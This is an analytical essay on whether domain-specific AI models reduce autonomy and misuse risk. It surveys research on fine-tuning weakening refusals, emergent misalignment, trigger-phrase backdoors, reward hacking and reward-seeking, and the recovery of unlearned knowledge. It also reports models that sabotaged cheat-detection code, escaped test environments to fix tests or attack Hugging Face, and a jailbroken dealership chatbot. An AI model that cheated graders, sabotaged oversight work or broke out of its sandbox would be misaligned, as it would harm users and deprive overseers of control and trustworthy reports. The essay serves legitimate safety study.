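A company could instead train a small model on legal text alone, but this may not work for difficult skills. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the Creation of Narrow AI*, tested the idea on an artificial task. They trained networks on strings of ones and zeros in which some bits selected a group of the others, and the network had to predict whether that group contained an odd number of ones. Harder versions used several groups at once. Networks trained only on the harder versions learned very slowly, but adding the easy versions to the training made them learn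 the hard ones much sooner.

Legal work may be similar. Estimating the money at risk in a contract takes arithmetic, ordinary reading and some knowledge of how businesses work, and a model probably learns these more easily from general text than from contracts. The experiment used small networks on a made-up problem, so it can't show how much general training a good legal model needs.

### Training on examples

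Developers usually then train the base model on documents and worked answers from the field. The main danger is forgetting, where training on one subject, such as tax law, makes the model worse at something else because the same parameters support many abilities.

Thomson Reuters adjusted all of its model's parameters and still reports very little forgetting. Its technical report describes improvements across a wide range of abilities, including some the company hadn't targeted. According to the newsletter, Thomson-1.0-Large narrowly beat GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 on tax, legal and news content, but was about 15 points behind both in factual accuracy on material from the open web. The training may not have caused this gap, because Qwen may have been just as far behind beforehand.

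How much a model forgets seems to depend on how it is trained. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained the same Qwen model on mathematics in two ways. The model often lost abilities outside mathematics when trained on worked examples, but largely kept them when trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts.

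*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) offers an explanation. A model that learns from its own attempts moves towards good answers it was already fairly likely to give. Training on examples written by someone else can move it towards answers it would hardly ever have given, which takes a larger change. In the paper's experiments, how much a model forgot depended on how far its answers on the new task had moved from the base model's.

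### Reinforcement learning on field tasks

Harvey used reinforcement learning to make Tenet from Kimi K3. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes tasks in which an attempt could take more than 1,000 turns. The training compared eight attempts at the same task, then made the model more likely to act as it had in the better ones and less likely to act as it had in the worse ones.

Harvey also restricted how much of Kimi K3 could change by using LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a small correction to each large matrix, or grid of numbers, in the model. If the original matrix is *W*, the trained model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are much thinner matrices. Harvey set their width, called the rank, to 64. For a matrix with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, *W* holds 64 million numbers, while *B* and *A* together hold 64 × (8,000 + 8,000), or about one million.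 *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) found that LoRA preserves more of a model's other abilities than adjusting every parameter does, though the model also learns less of the new subject.

Training raised Tenet's scores by a little over six points on each of the two outside legal tests where it improved. On Redline Bench, where models negotiate changes to a contract, Tenet scored 55.5% and Kimi K3 scored 49.3%, according to Fireworks AI. On the legal part of APEX Agents, Tenet scored 74.0% and Kimi K3 scored 67.5% in the same software. Both tests involve law, so they don't measure how training affected Tenet's abilities in other fields.

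Harvey's November 2026 experiments provide better evidence on that point. Beam was one of the US models that Harvey trained on legal work. The training included no software tasks, yet Beam's score on a software benchmark rose by about 65% in relative terms, which could mean going from 10% to 16.5% or from 40% to 66%. Beam also improved on banking and consulting tasks.

The most likely explanation is that the training taught Beam to work through long tasks of any kind. A legal agent has to find the right files, remember what it read hundreds of steps earlier, recover when a command fails and check the finished document against the request. A coding agent does much the same with a folder of code. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026), about an earlier project on the same kind of task, similarly notes that Legal Agent Bench also tests sustained attention,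 tool use, document handling and consistency.

Tenet's results support this explanation, since training improved its finished work without adding much to its legal knowledge.

Beam also had plenty of room to improve. In Vals AI's November run, the original Beam completed only 4.58% of Legal Agent Bench tasks, taking just under two minutes per task. If a model stops too soon, learning to work longer could greatly improve its results in every field. But more time doesn't guarantee a better result, since Claude Fable 5.2 took more than half an hour per task and completed only 5%.

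Other explanations are possible. Harvey's software may have helped Beam, as it helped Kimi K3 on APEX Agents. Beam may also have been undertrained, in which case a better-trained model would gain less. A good test would train separate copies of one base model on equally long tasks in law, accounting and software development, run them all in identical software, and compare each copy's gains in all three fields. If legal training improved software development almost as much as training in that field did, the carry-over explanation would be much more convincing.

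If training a model on one domain improved its general abilities even modestly, there would be less reason to hope that domain models are narrow. A law firm paying for a better legal agent would also be paying for training that makes the model a better general agent.

### Limits in the product

After training, a company can restrict the product by instructing the model to discuss only legal matters, having a second model block requests on other subjects, and withholding tools such as a web browser. These measures don't change the model's parameters, so it still has its other abilities even if users can't easily use them.

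Instructions can fail to keep a general model within one domain. In December 2023, visitors to a California Chevrolet dealer's website found that its sales assistant ran on ChatGPT. They got it to write code, and one got it to agree to sell him a new car for a dollar. Current models are probably harder to divert, but the example shows how much a product sold for one domain can do outside it.

Withholding tools is more dependable. If a model has no way to make payments, a user can't get it to pay anyone. But strict limits can make a product less useful, as UpToDate's frequent refusals in the NYU study suggest. Anyone who has a model's weights can also run it without the product's limits.

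### What fine-tuning does to safeguards

Developers train general models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help poisoning someone. Later training can weaken these refusals even when the new data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and tested them with 330 harmful requests. The share of requests that received a fully harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 Chat, and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

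Fine-tuning on some harmless data makes a model far more likely to comply with harmful requests than fine-tuning on other harmless data. In *What Is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) searched ordinary training sets for the examples whose effect on a model most resembled that of harmful ones. After fine-tuning on 100 of these examples, a model complied with more than 70% of harmful requests, compared with less than 20% after fine-tuning on randomly chosen examples. Many of the damaging examples were lists or mathematics questions, which a company preparing medical or financial data would have no obvious reason to remove.

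Models adapted for particular fields show the same problem. Robust Intelligence, a company that sold AI security, tested versions of Llama 2 Chat that researchers had adapted for biomedicine, finance and law. *Fine-Tuning LLMs Breaks Their Safety and Security Alignment* (2024) reported that these versions were more than three times as likely as the original to follow jailbreak instructions, which try to get a model to ignore its safeguards, and over 22 times as likely to produce a harmful response. The second figure is so large partly because the original rarely gave harmful responses. The company had a commercial interest in these results, but they are consistent with what Qi and colleagues found.

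The best-known medical test is *MedSafetyBench* (Han, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), a set of 1,800 requests that would violate the American Medical Association's principles of ethics, each with a safe reply. *MedSafetyBench* found that medical models complied with harmful requests, both medical and general, more readily than general chat models did.

This comparison doesn't show that medical training removed the safeguards, because several of the medical models, including Meditron and Med42, came from versions of Llama that had never had safety training. A buyer would face the same risk whether the safeguards were removed or never added. In the same study, inexpensive fine-tuning on some of the benchmark's own safe replies made the medical models safer and preserved their medical performance.

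A medical model can score well on benchmarks and still be unsafe. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025), Yang, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models to give harmful advice, such as discouraging vaccination. The models still did about as well as before on standard medical benchmarks. A hospital therefore has to test separately for refusals and harmful advice after every round of training.

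The models in most of these studies are two or more generations old. Newer ones may keep their refusals better, but this is hard to tell from what the makers of domain models publish. The nine benchmarks that Harvey describes for Tenet all measure professional skill, not whether Tenet still refuses what Kimi K3 refused.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model behaves in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

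The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time. It praised tyrants, gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The fine-tuned model's rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions that the team had chosen in advance. An open-weight Qwen coding model had a rate of about 5% on the eight questions. A later version of the paper, which *Nature* published in January 2026, reports a rate of about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

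The model apparently became misaligned because the assistant in its training data was harming users who trusted it. The flawed code alone didn't cause the change. The same kind of answers did not produce misalignment when users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and neither did secure code.

The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when the request contained a certain phrase. Without the phrase, fewer than 0.1% of its answers were misaligned, so a buyer's ordinary tests would almost certainly have missed the problem.

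*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later tested the effect with data closer to the fields that buy domain models: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. After training on this data, up to 40% of a model's answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

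Results vary a great deal between models. *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) fine-tuned nine open-weight models on insecure code and found misalignment in only 0.68% of answers, compared with 0.07% before training.

Researchers at OpenAI have the most developed explanation. A model's original training includes text by and about many kinds of people, including malicious ones, and later training on deliberately bad advice may strengthen the model's tendency to write like a malicious person on any subject. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity that they linked to a "toxic persona". Strengthening this pattern made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made a misaligned model behave better.

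Turner, Soligo and colleagues later asked why the model doesn't learn to give bad advice on only the one subject. They were able to train a model that did, but only by also penalising it for changing its behaviour on other subjects. A model could do equally well on the training data with a smaller change to its parameters if it became harmful in general, so ordinary training tends to find that solution first.

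A competent hospital or law firm is unlikely to cause this misalignment by accident when training a model on worked examples. The OpenAI team mixed correct and incorrect answers in the training data and found that misalignment appeared once the share of incorrect answers reached a threshold between 25% and 75%, depending on the subject. A medical data set with a few per cent of mistakes would be well below that. A few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour.

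Reinforcement learning seems the more realistic source of trouble, because a model can find ways to earn reward without doing the work. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers first gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program stop early and report success. They then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating worked.

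Once the model had learned to cheat, it became misaligned in other ways. When asked to help with code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation, but misalignment remained in some agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked much better. It still cheated, but misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% or more.

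A legal agent could cheat in similar ways, perhaps by wording a memo so that the grading model accepts a point the memo never really makes. There is no evidence that Tenet does this. But a company that trains a model to satisfy an AI grader has good reason to look for such behaviour in long tasks as well as in chat.

### Making a model narrow in fact

The cheapest way to remove an ability from a model, rather than just leave it unused, is unlearning, which trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject. Unlearning tends to hide knowledge more than erase it. Łucki, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous abilities that a leading method had suppressed (*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, 2024). Deeb and Roger taught models some of the suppressed facts, tested them on the others, and report recovering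 88% of the original accuracy (*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, 2024). A bank that bought such a model and fine-tuned it on its own data might unintentionally restore the suppressed abilities.

Leaving the material out from the start works much better. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed text about biology that could help someone make a weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. To filter the text, they searched for documents containing suspicious terms and used a small language model to select which of those to remove. The strictest filter removed roughly 8 to 9% of the documents, and filtering increased the computation by less than 1%.

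The filtered models scored close to chance on questions about the removed subject, with no measurable loss on other subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times what existing methods applied after training could withstand. The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use the information if it appears in the prompt, so an agent with a web browser might find what its training left out.

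Training a small model from scratch on filtered data is practical. O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter model on about 550 billion tokens. By a common rule of thumb (6 × parameters × tokens), that takes about 2.3 × 10²² operations, or around 16,000 hours on a chip that does 400 trillion useful operations a second. Harvey used far more, 220,000 chip-hours, on Tenet, and its chips were faster. But a 6.9-billion-parameter model is far too weak to replace Kimi K3, and Harvey could not filter Kimi K3's training data because Moonshot had already trained the model.

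*Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) refines the method by removing individual words or parts of words from the training data, so the model can still learn from the rest of a document. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine from models while preserving related knowledge such as biology. In their largest models, learning medicine to a given level took about 7,000 times as much computation as it would have without the filter. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging, though their largest model was still tiny by frontier standards.

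Other researchers have tried to get similar durability without perfect filtering. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes setting aside some of a model's parameters for the unwanted subject. During training, text labelled as belonging to that subject adjusts only those parameters, and the developer deletes them at the end. The team used this method to remove knowledge of biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took seven times as many training steps as after ordinary unlearning.

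A developer can also start with a finished model if it is willing to repeat much of the training. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that first applies ordinary unlearning, then adds random noise to the parameters of a copy and trains that copy to imitate the unlearned model's answers. The copy learns the unlearned model's visible behaviour but not the knowledge hidden behind it. At the strongest setting, the copy resisted retraining as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% as much computing. These tests used small models and removed Korean or some kinds of arithmetic. The method also made unlearning more durable on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

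All these methods remove a chosen subject and keep everything else, whereas a truly narrow legal model would need to keep law and remove nearly everything else. Michaud and colleagues tried something closer to this by pruning, which deletes the parts of a network that contribute least to a chosen skill. They found that skills were rarely confined to separate parts, so deleting everything that seemed irrelevant also damaged the skill they wanted to keep. Extra training that pushed the chosen skill into fewer parts helped. Pruning could also work better than training a small model to imitate the large one, but the experiments used small networks and simple skills.

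None of the methods discussed here could easily remove the abilities that make a general agent useful, such as planning, persistence and skill with tools. A model that drafts a board memo from hundreds of files needs all of them. A developer could perhaps remove virology from a legal agent with little effect on its legal work, but the agent could still carry out long tasks in other fields.

The four kinds of specialised AI therefore differ greatly in how much general ability they keep:

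| Kind of specialised AI | Example | General abilities it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| General model with a document collection and instructions | The European hospital's assistant, on Qwen3-235B | All of them, though the product may stop users from reaching some |
| General model with post-training for one field | Harvey Tenet, Thomson-1.0-Large | Most of them; work on long tasks in other fields may improve, and refusals may weaken |
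| Language model trained on one field's text from the start | BloombergGPT, although almost half its text was general | Reading and writing, plus whatever its training text covered |
| Model that is not a language model | WeatherNext, RFdiffusion | Almost none; it can't follow written instructions or choose tools, though a general agent can run it |

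## Would a shift to domain models lower the risk from autonomous AI?

Domain models would lower autonomy risk in the organisations that bought them if they could take fewer harmful actions than general agents, or were less likely to attempt them. Most of the language models now sold for law or medicine probably meet neither condition. They inherit planning skills from the general models they are built on, and their makers increasingly set them up as agents. The best arguments for the safety of narrow systems apply to systems much narrower than these.

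### The case for bounded systems

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes this case most fully. It proposes thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing one kind of task, rather than as the single mind pursuing a goal that researchers had often pictured. Drexler argues that together the services could do anything a single superintelligent agent could, including the research needed to develop new services. Companies could still sell agents, but no agent would have to be in charge.

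In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised 2025), Aguirre argues that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He wants developers to avoid that combination and build powerful tools instead. WeatherNext would easily qualify, since it forecasts very well but does nothing else and takes no actions.

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, wants AI that surpasses human experts on particular problems and stays under human control. He called this "humanist superintelligence" in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), and TelecomTalk quotes him citing Microsoft's medical diagnosis work as an example. Microsoft's diagnostic system is less specialised than it sounds, because it directed general language models, including OpenAI's o3, through a series of questions and tests. Suleyman's team also plans to build its own frontier models,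 according to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025).

The three authors differ in emphasis, but the argument they share runs roughly like this:

1. A bounded task has a defined result, a deadline and a budget. Translating a contract by noon is bounded, while increasing a hospital's income is not.
2. A system that has finished a bounded task gains nothing by continuing, so it has little use for extra money, access or time.
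3. A system built for one kind of task lacks many of the skills it would need to get those things anyway.
4. People see the result before anything else happens, so they can reject a bad one.

A bounded system therefore has less reason to act outside its task, and less room to do so.

The claim about reasons is the weaker of the two. A deadline limits what a system can gain afterwards, but it doesn't stop the system from taking a harmful shortcut before then. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. The task was small and had a clear end, and the model went outside the environment because that was a way to finish it.

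The claim that specialised systems have less room to act outside their task is stronger, but it depends on how developers make them. Companies now usually adapt one general model to many tasks, whereas in 2019 it was natural to expect them to train each service for its own task, so that a translation service could only translate. Harvey's experiments with Beam suggest that legal training can even improve a model's work on software. Harvey Tenet has nearly as much room to act outside its task as Kimi K3, unless the software around it limits it, while WeatherNext has little.

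### Why tools tend to become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen raises a different objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Branwen argues that agents would outcompete AI that only gives information and leaves people to approve and carry out every action, partly because waiting for people is slow and partly because agents would be more intelligent.

One of Harvey's practice tasks can take 1,000 turns. If a lawyer spent 30 seconds approving each turn, the approvals alone would take over eight hours.

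Branwen also argues that being an agent should make a system more intelligent. A system learns more from well-chosen data than from whatever someone happens to give it, and an agent can look for the cases it finds hardest. It can spend a second on an easy question and an hour on a difficult one. It can also take actions that produce new information, such as running a program to see whether it works. Training can improve each of these choices, so a system that makes them well should outperform one that can't make them.

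Language models only partly fit this account. They gain much of their ability by learning to predict a fixed body of text, without choosing data or taking actions. A developer could in principle stop there and sell the result as a tool. But developers go on to train the same models for agent work because, as *Aren't AIs just tools?* points out, customers want it.

Current use mostly supports Branwen. Agents account for about 80% of the tokens that pass through the model marketplace OpenRouter. This figure exaggerates how often people choose agents, because an agent uses far more tokens per request than a chatbot does. If agents used 50 times as many tokens per request, 80% of tokens would come from about 7% of requests. Tokens may still be the better measure of autonomy risk, since a system that takes more steps has more chances to take a harmful one.

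Branwen's argument is about autonomy, not breadth, so it applies within a single field too and doesn't show that general models must beat domain models. OpenEvidence began by answering questions and later added a research agent, DeepConsult. Harvey moved from answering lawyers' requests to training models that search a client's files and write the memo. If Branwen is right, domain products will keep becoming more autonomous, and a hospital that replaces its general agent with a medical product may still end up with an agent.

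Weather forecasting is a partial exception. WeatherNext doesn't select data or choose actions when it makes a forecast, yet its forecasts are competitive with those of the best human forecasters. A tool is enough here because the input arrives in a standard form and the useful output is always of the same kind. Few jobs in a hospital or law firm are like this, although predicting readmissions is.

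Buyers can also accept a slower system. AdventHealth's physician advisers use ChatGPT to draft a rationale for a person to work from, and a hospital that is liable for its mistakes has good reason to keep a person involved. Branwen predicts what competition will reward, so the argument is weaker where errors have serious consequences for buyers.

### When many narrow models act as one agent

A company could also build an agent out of narrow models. *Small Language Models Are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), by Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues at Nvidia, recommends something close to this. The paper notes that many of an agent's calls to a language model are for repetitive jobs, such as extracting a date or putting an answer into a fixed format. A small model tuned for the job can do this more cheaply. The paper estimates that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the calls in three open-source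 agents.

If companies move some of an agent's calls from a general model to specialised models, they will use more specialised models but won't necessarily use agents less. The calls that determine the agent's next step will probably be the hardest to move. If a general model still handles those, the company still has a general agent, but one that is cheaper to run.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of many agents that have different skills and tools and hand work to one another, though none is generally intelligent alone. It points out that most safety research assumes a single system and could miss this. The patchwork closely resembles Drexler's collection of services. Drexler thought the structure gave people more ways to keep control, while Tomašev and colleagues worry about abilities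 and failures that nobody would find by examining one agent at a time.

Both could be right about different systems. A collection of narrow models carries the risks of a general agent when at least one component can plan new steps towards a goal, the components act on one another's output without a person checking it, and their combined permissions allow serious harm.

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts whether an insurer will refuse a claim, another that drafts the diagnosis from a doctor's notes, and a program that submits the claim. A person reads each draft before submission. The hospital then replaces that person with a loop that requests new drafts until the predicted chance of refusal is low enough. If each draft has a 10% chance of exaggerating the illness, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 drafts does, and the predictor may well give that draft a lower chance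 of refusal than the accurate ones. The hospital would end up with false diagnoses in its records, although neither model had that as a goal.

This system is still less dangerous than a general agent in one respect. Its loop is a fixed program, so it can't respond to a blocked claim by writing to the insurer or looking for another doctor's password. If the hospital replaces the loop with a general model, that model can improvise and use the medical models as tools. The Claude agents that designed proteins used this arrangement.

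Joining models also makes testing harder. Ten models have 45 possible pairs and 30 models have 435, not counting longer chains. A supplier can test its own model thoroughly and still not know what happens when another company's model reads the output. But messages between separate models are usually easier to inspect than activity inside one large model, so a buyer that logs and reviews them could gain some of the control that Drexler hoped for.

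Buyers may not often take this route. An October 2026 Anthropic guide reports that one agent often beat a team of specialists. Anthropic sells general models, and a "specialist" in such a team is often the same general model with different instructions, so the result is weak evidence about teams of real domain models. Still, agents lose information when they pass work to each other, and a single agent that has read the whole file avoids that problem.

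### Varied training and reward-seeking

Even if a domain model is as capable as a general one, its training might make it less inclined to misbehave. The most specific argument for this is about reward-seeking. In reinforcement learning, a model can earn a high grade by doing the work well or by working out what the grader will accept. A reward-seeker is a model that habitually works out what the grader will reward and acts on it.

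*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a late training version of an OpenAI model for a random odd number. The input also contained what looked like stray technical data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered "4".

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published it on 3 December. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

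#### How a trait spreads

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, worked on the same question and give a simple formula for one step of training. Let *s* measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let *T* be the average of *s* over all the model's answers. Let *ω* be the probability of an answer after the training step divided by its probability before. For a trait that is visible in the answer itself, the change in *T* is

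Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*)

The covariance on the right is positive when answers that show the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose 20% of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.95 times as likely. The share of flattering answers rises to 0.2 × 1.2 = 24%, an increase of four percentage points, which matches the covariance of 0.04. This can happen even if the grader doesn't reward flattery, as long as flattering answers get higher grades for some other reason.

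Biologists call this the Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads through a population under natural selection. It also shows that a trait can't spread this way if no answers have it at the start.

The variety of training tasks affects which strategies get the most practice. Suppose a developer can run 100,000 practice attempts. If every attempt involves the same kind of contract, a trick that works only on that kind of contract can be reinforced 100,000 times. If the developer spreads the attempts evenly over 1,000 different tasks, a trick that works on only one task gets about 100 attempts. Working out what the grader rewards could help in all 1,000 tasks, so it can still be reinforced up to 100,000 times.

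*Physics of RL*, an earlier post by a researcher who studies these habits, explores the same idea in a toy model. In its simulations, when training included more kinds of task, reward-seeking could start out rarer and still dominate by the end, provided it helped on average and carried over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills did. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and recommends experiments before relying much on the details. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly suggests that training may reinforce motives that apply in more situations, but treats this as far from certain.

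A reader of *Physics of RL* raised the good objection that arithmetic also carries over between tasks but isn't reward-seeking. Varied training should strengthen honest general skills, such as checking one's work, for the same reason it strengthens reward-seeking. Which grows faster probably depends on how easy the graders are to fool.

#### What this implies for narrow training

If the prediction is right, a model trained only on legal tasks should be less likely to become a reward-seeker than a model trained with the same amount of computing on law, software and science. This would be a surprising safety advantage for domain models, because it would come from their training rather than from limits on what they know.

 

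But current domain models probably get little of this advantage. Harvey made Tenet from Kimi K3, so Tenet started with any reward-seeking habit Kimi K3 had learned. If that habit also earned higher grades on legal tasks, Harvey's training would have strengthened it.

Legal training may also be less narrow than it sounds. The argument depends on whether one strategy works across all the tasks, and Harvey used a language model to grade about 1,750 of them. A way of getting high scores from the grading model could help with all of those tasks, whereas a technique for spotting risks in a software contract helps with only a few. By this reasoning, a domain developer could reduce the danger by using several different graders, including people, while keeping the legal work just as varied.

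Narrow training can also teach bad habits, even when the tasks are all of one kind. Soubki and colleagues trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggested answer, and the model earned reward only for choosing the correct answer. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests, after seeing just 1,600 training questions. *Physics of RL* likewise finds that reward-seeking can win out over the direct approach in a single environment if it starts out more effective or improves faster.

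Højmark and colleagues provide the best evidence that reward-seeking grows in a real training run. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in a run without safety training and made two copies of each. One copy read invented documents saying that graders reward one style of code and the user or developer prefers another. The other copy read documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy used the style its documents said graders reward 70% of the time, and the second used that same style 30% of the time, the "grader gap" would be 40 points.

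The gap tended to grow during training, while the model's preferences between other authorities changed much less. The late version's honesty also depended far more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, a model had to promise not to use a restricted tool, then needed that tool to finish its task.

These results don't show that variety caused the change, because the later versions also had more training. A direct test would be to train two copies of one base model with the same amount of compute, one on law alone and the other on a mixture of fields, and then compare their grader gaps. Harvey could learn something useful with less work by measuring the gap in Kimi K3 and in Tenet.

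Training a model to behave well in one domain can also improve its behaviour in others. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning with health conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. Compared with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, the new model did better on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and cheating on coding tasks.

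The other 95% of the training was the same for both models, so the experiment didn't test training on health alone. It suggests that what a medical developer rewards could matter more than the medical subject matter. The effect may be hard to reproduce. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, got similar results from training one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, on several fields, but much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

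### Limits on the model and limits on its permissions

A buyer can't easily find out whether a model is a reward-seeker. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one can act identically while a grader is watching. Permissions are easier to check, because a hospital can see whether an account can change a diagnosis.

Limiting an agent's permissions can reduce risk by much more than switching to a domain model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hospital's general agent tries to make a harmful change to a patient's record once in 10,000 tasks and succeeds half the time, causing one harmful change in 20,000 tasks. If a domain model tried half as often and succeeded at the same rate, it would cause one in 40,000. If the hospital kept the general agent but withdrew its permission to edit records, so that only 1% of attempts succeeded, the rate would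 fall to one in a million.

This can give buyers most of the safety that people hope to get from domain models, whichever kind of model they choose. Buyers who treat the word "medical" as a safety feature might give a medical model more access than they would give a general agent, which could leave them worse off.

But limiting an agent's permissions also makes it less useful, since an agent that can't edit records can't correct them. The limits also work only as long as the model can't get around them. A general model with strong hacking skills may find a flaw in the software that confines it, but a narrow model that never learned those skills is much less likely to, even if it tries. WeatherNext can't look for a password, and a legal model trained on filtered data might not know how to exploit one. We can't assume the same of Tenet, because it comes from a general model that can write code.

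The safest option for a buyer is a model that lacks the skills to escape its limits and has only the permissions its work requires. Few products sold to hospitals and law firms use a model that lacks those skills, but any buyer can insist on restricted permissions.

### Risks that arise before a sale

Neither kind of limit protects anyone from a model that causes harm while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026, several models OpenAI was testing hacked their way out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, as Forlini (2026) reports in Fortune. OpenAI published the findings of its investigation in August, and two independent research firms published technical reports the same day.

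Anthropic has disclosed incidents too. *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices* (Sam, 2026), a personal newsletter, describes both companies' admissions that models had hacked outside sites during internal cybersecurity tests on several occasions. Some people blame careless security at the companies, while others think developers are starting to lose control of their models. These explanations are compatible, since weak security is more dangerous when a model is good at finding weaknesses.

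Whichever explanation is better, no customer's purchase put those agents into the test environments. A hospital that had replaced ChatGPT with OpenEvidence in June would have had fewer general agents on its own wards, but the attack on Hugging Face could still have happened in the same way. Such a switch also wouldn't directly prevent harm from the models that AI companies use internally for their own research. Buyers could reduce these risks only by changing which models companies build or how soon they build them.

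A shift to domain models could also create more places where such an accident might happen. Companies that train legal or financial agents have to let them run programs and work through long tasks before selling them. Harvey's models are probably less skilled at hacking than the ones OpenAI and Anthropic were testing, but a company that specialises in law may also have less experience containing agents. If dozens of companies start with the strongest open-weight models available, each will need a test environment that can contain a capable general agent, even if it is only training the agent in tax law.

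## Would a shift to domain models lower the risk of misuse?

A shift to domain models would probably do little to lower the risk of misuse, and in biology it could raise that risk. Restricted permissions make an agent less likely to cause accidents, but they do little to prevent misuse, because a person who wants to cause harm will pick a system without them. The risk depends on how much a system adds to the harm that person could already do, who can get hold of it, and whether anyone can monitor its users and stop those who misuse it.

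Specialisation directly affects only how much a model could help an attacker. WeatherNext, a weather forecasting model, would help very little, while a model trained on virus genomes might help more than a chatbot does. Access and monitoring depend mostly on whether the developer runs the model on its own servers, which every request must pass through, or publishes the weights for anyone to download.

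### Biological design tools

A biological design tool is a domain model that works directly on genetic sequences, proteins or other molecules. RFdiffusion, which generates protein shapes, is one example. It takes technical input and returns technical output, and can't explain either. A general model may produce worse designs, but a beginner can learn from it, ask it follow-up questions and get help when something goes wrong.

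*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes how biosecurity researchers first divided these risks. General models "raise the floor" by giving novices knowledge that experts already have. Design tools "raise the ceiling" by letting experts design something more dangerous than they could before. On this view, if there were more design tools and fewer general models, novices would be less capable and experts more capable. There are far more novices than experts, but one expert could do more damage, so it isn't obvious whether this would be safer.

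Researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe tried to measure the danger of AI-enabled biological tools in their 2025 Global Risk Index. They found 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and chose 57 of the most advanced for closer study. They assessed each tool's maturity, availability and capabilities that could be misused, and combined the results into one score (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*).

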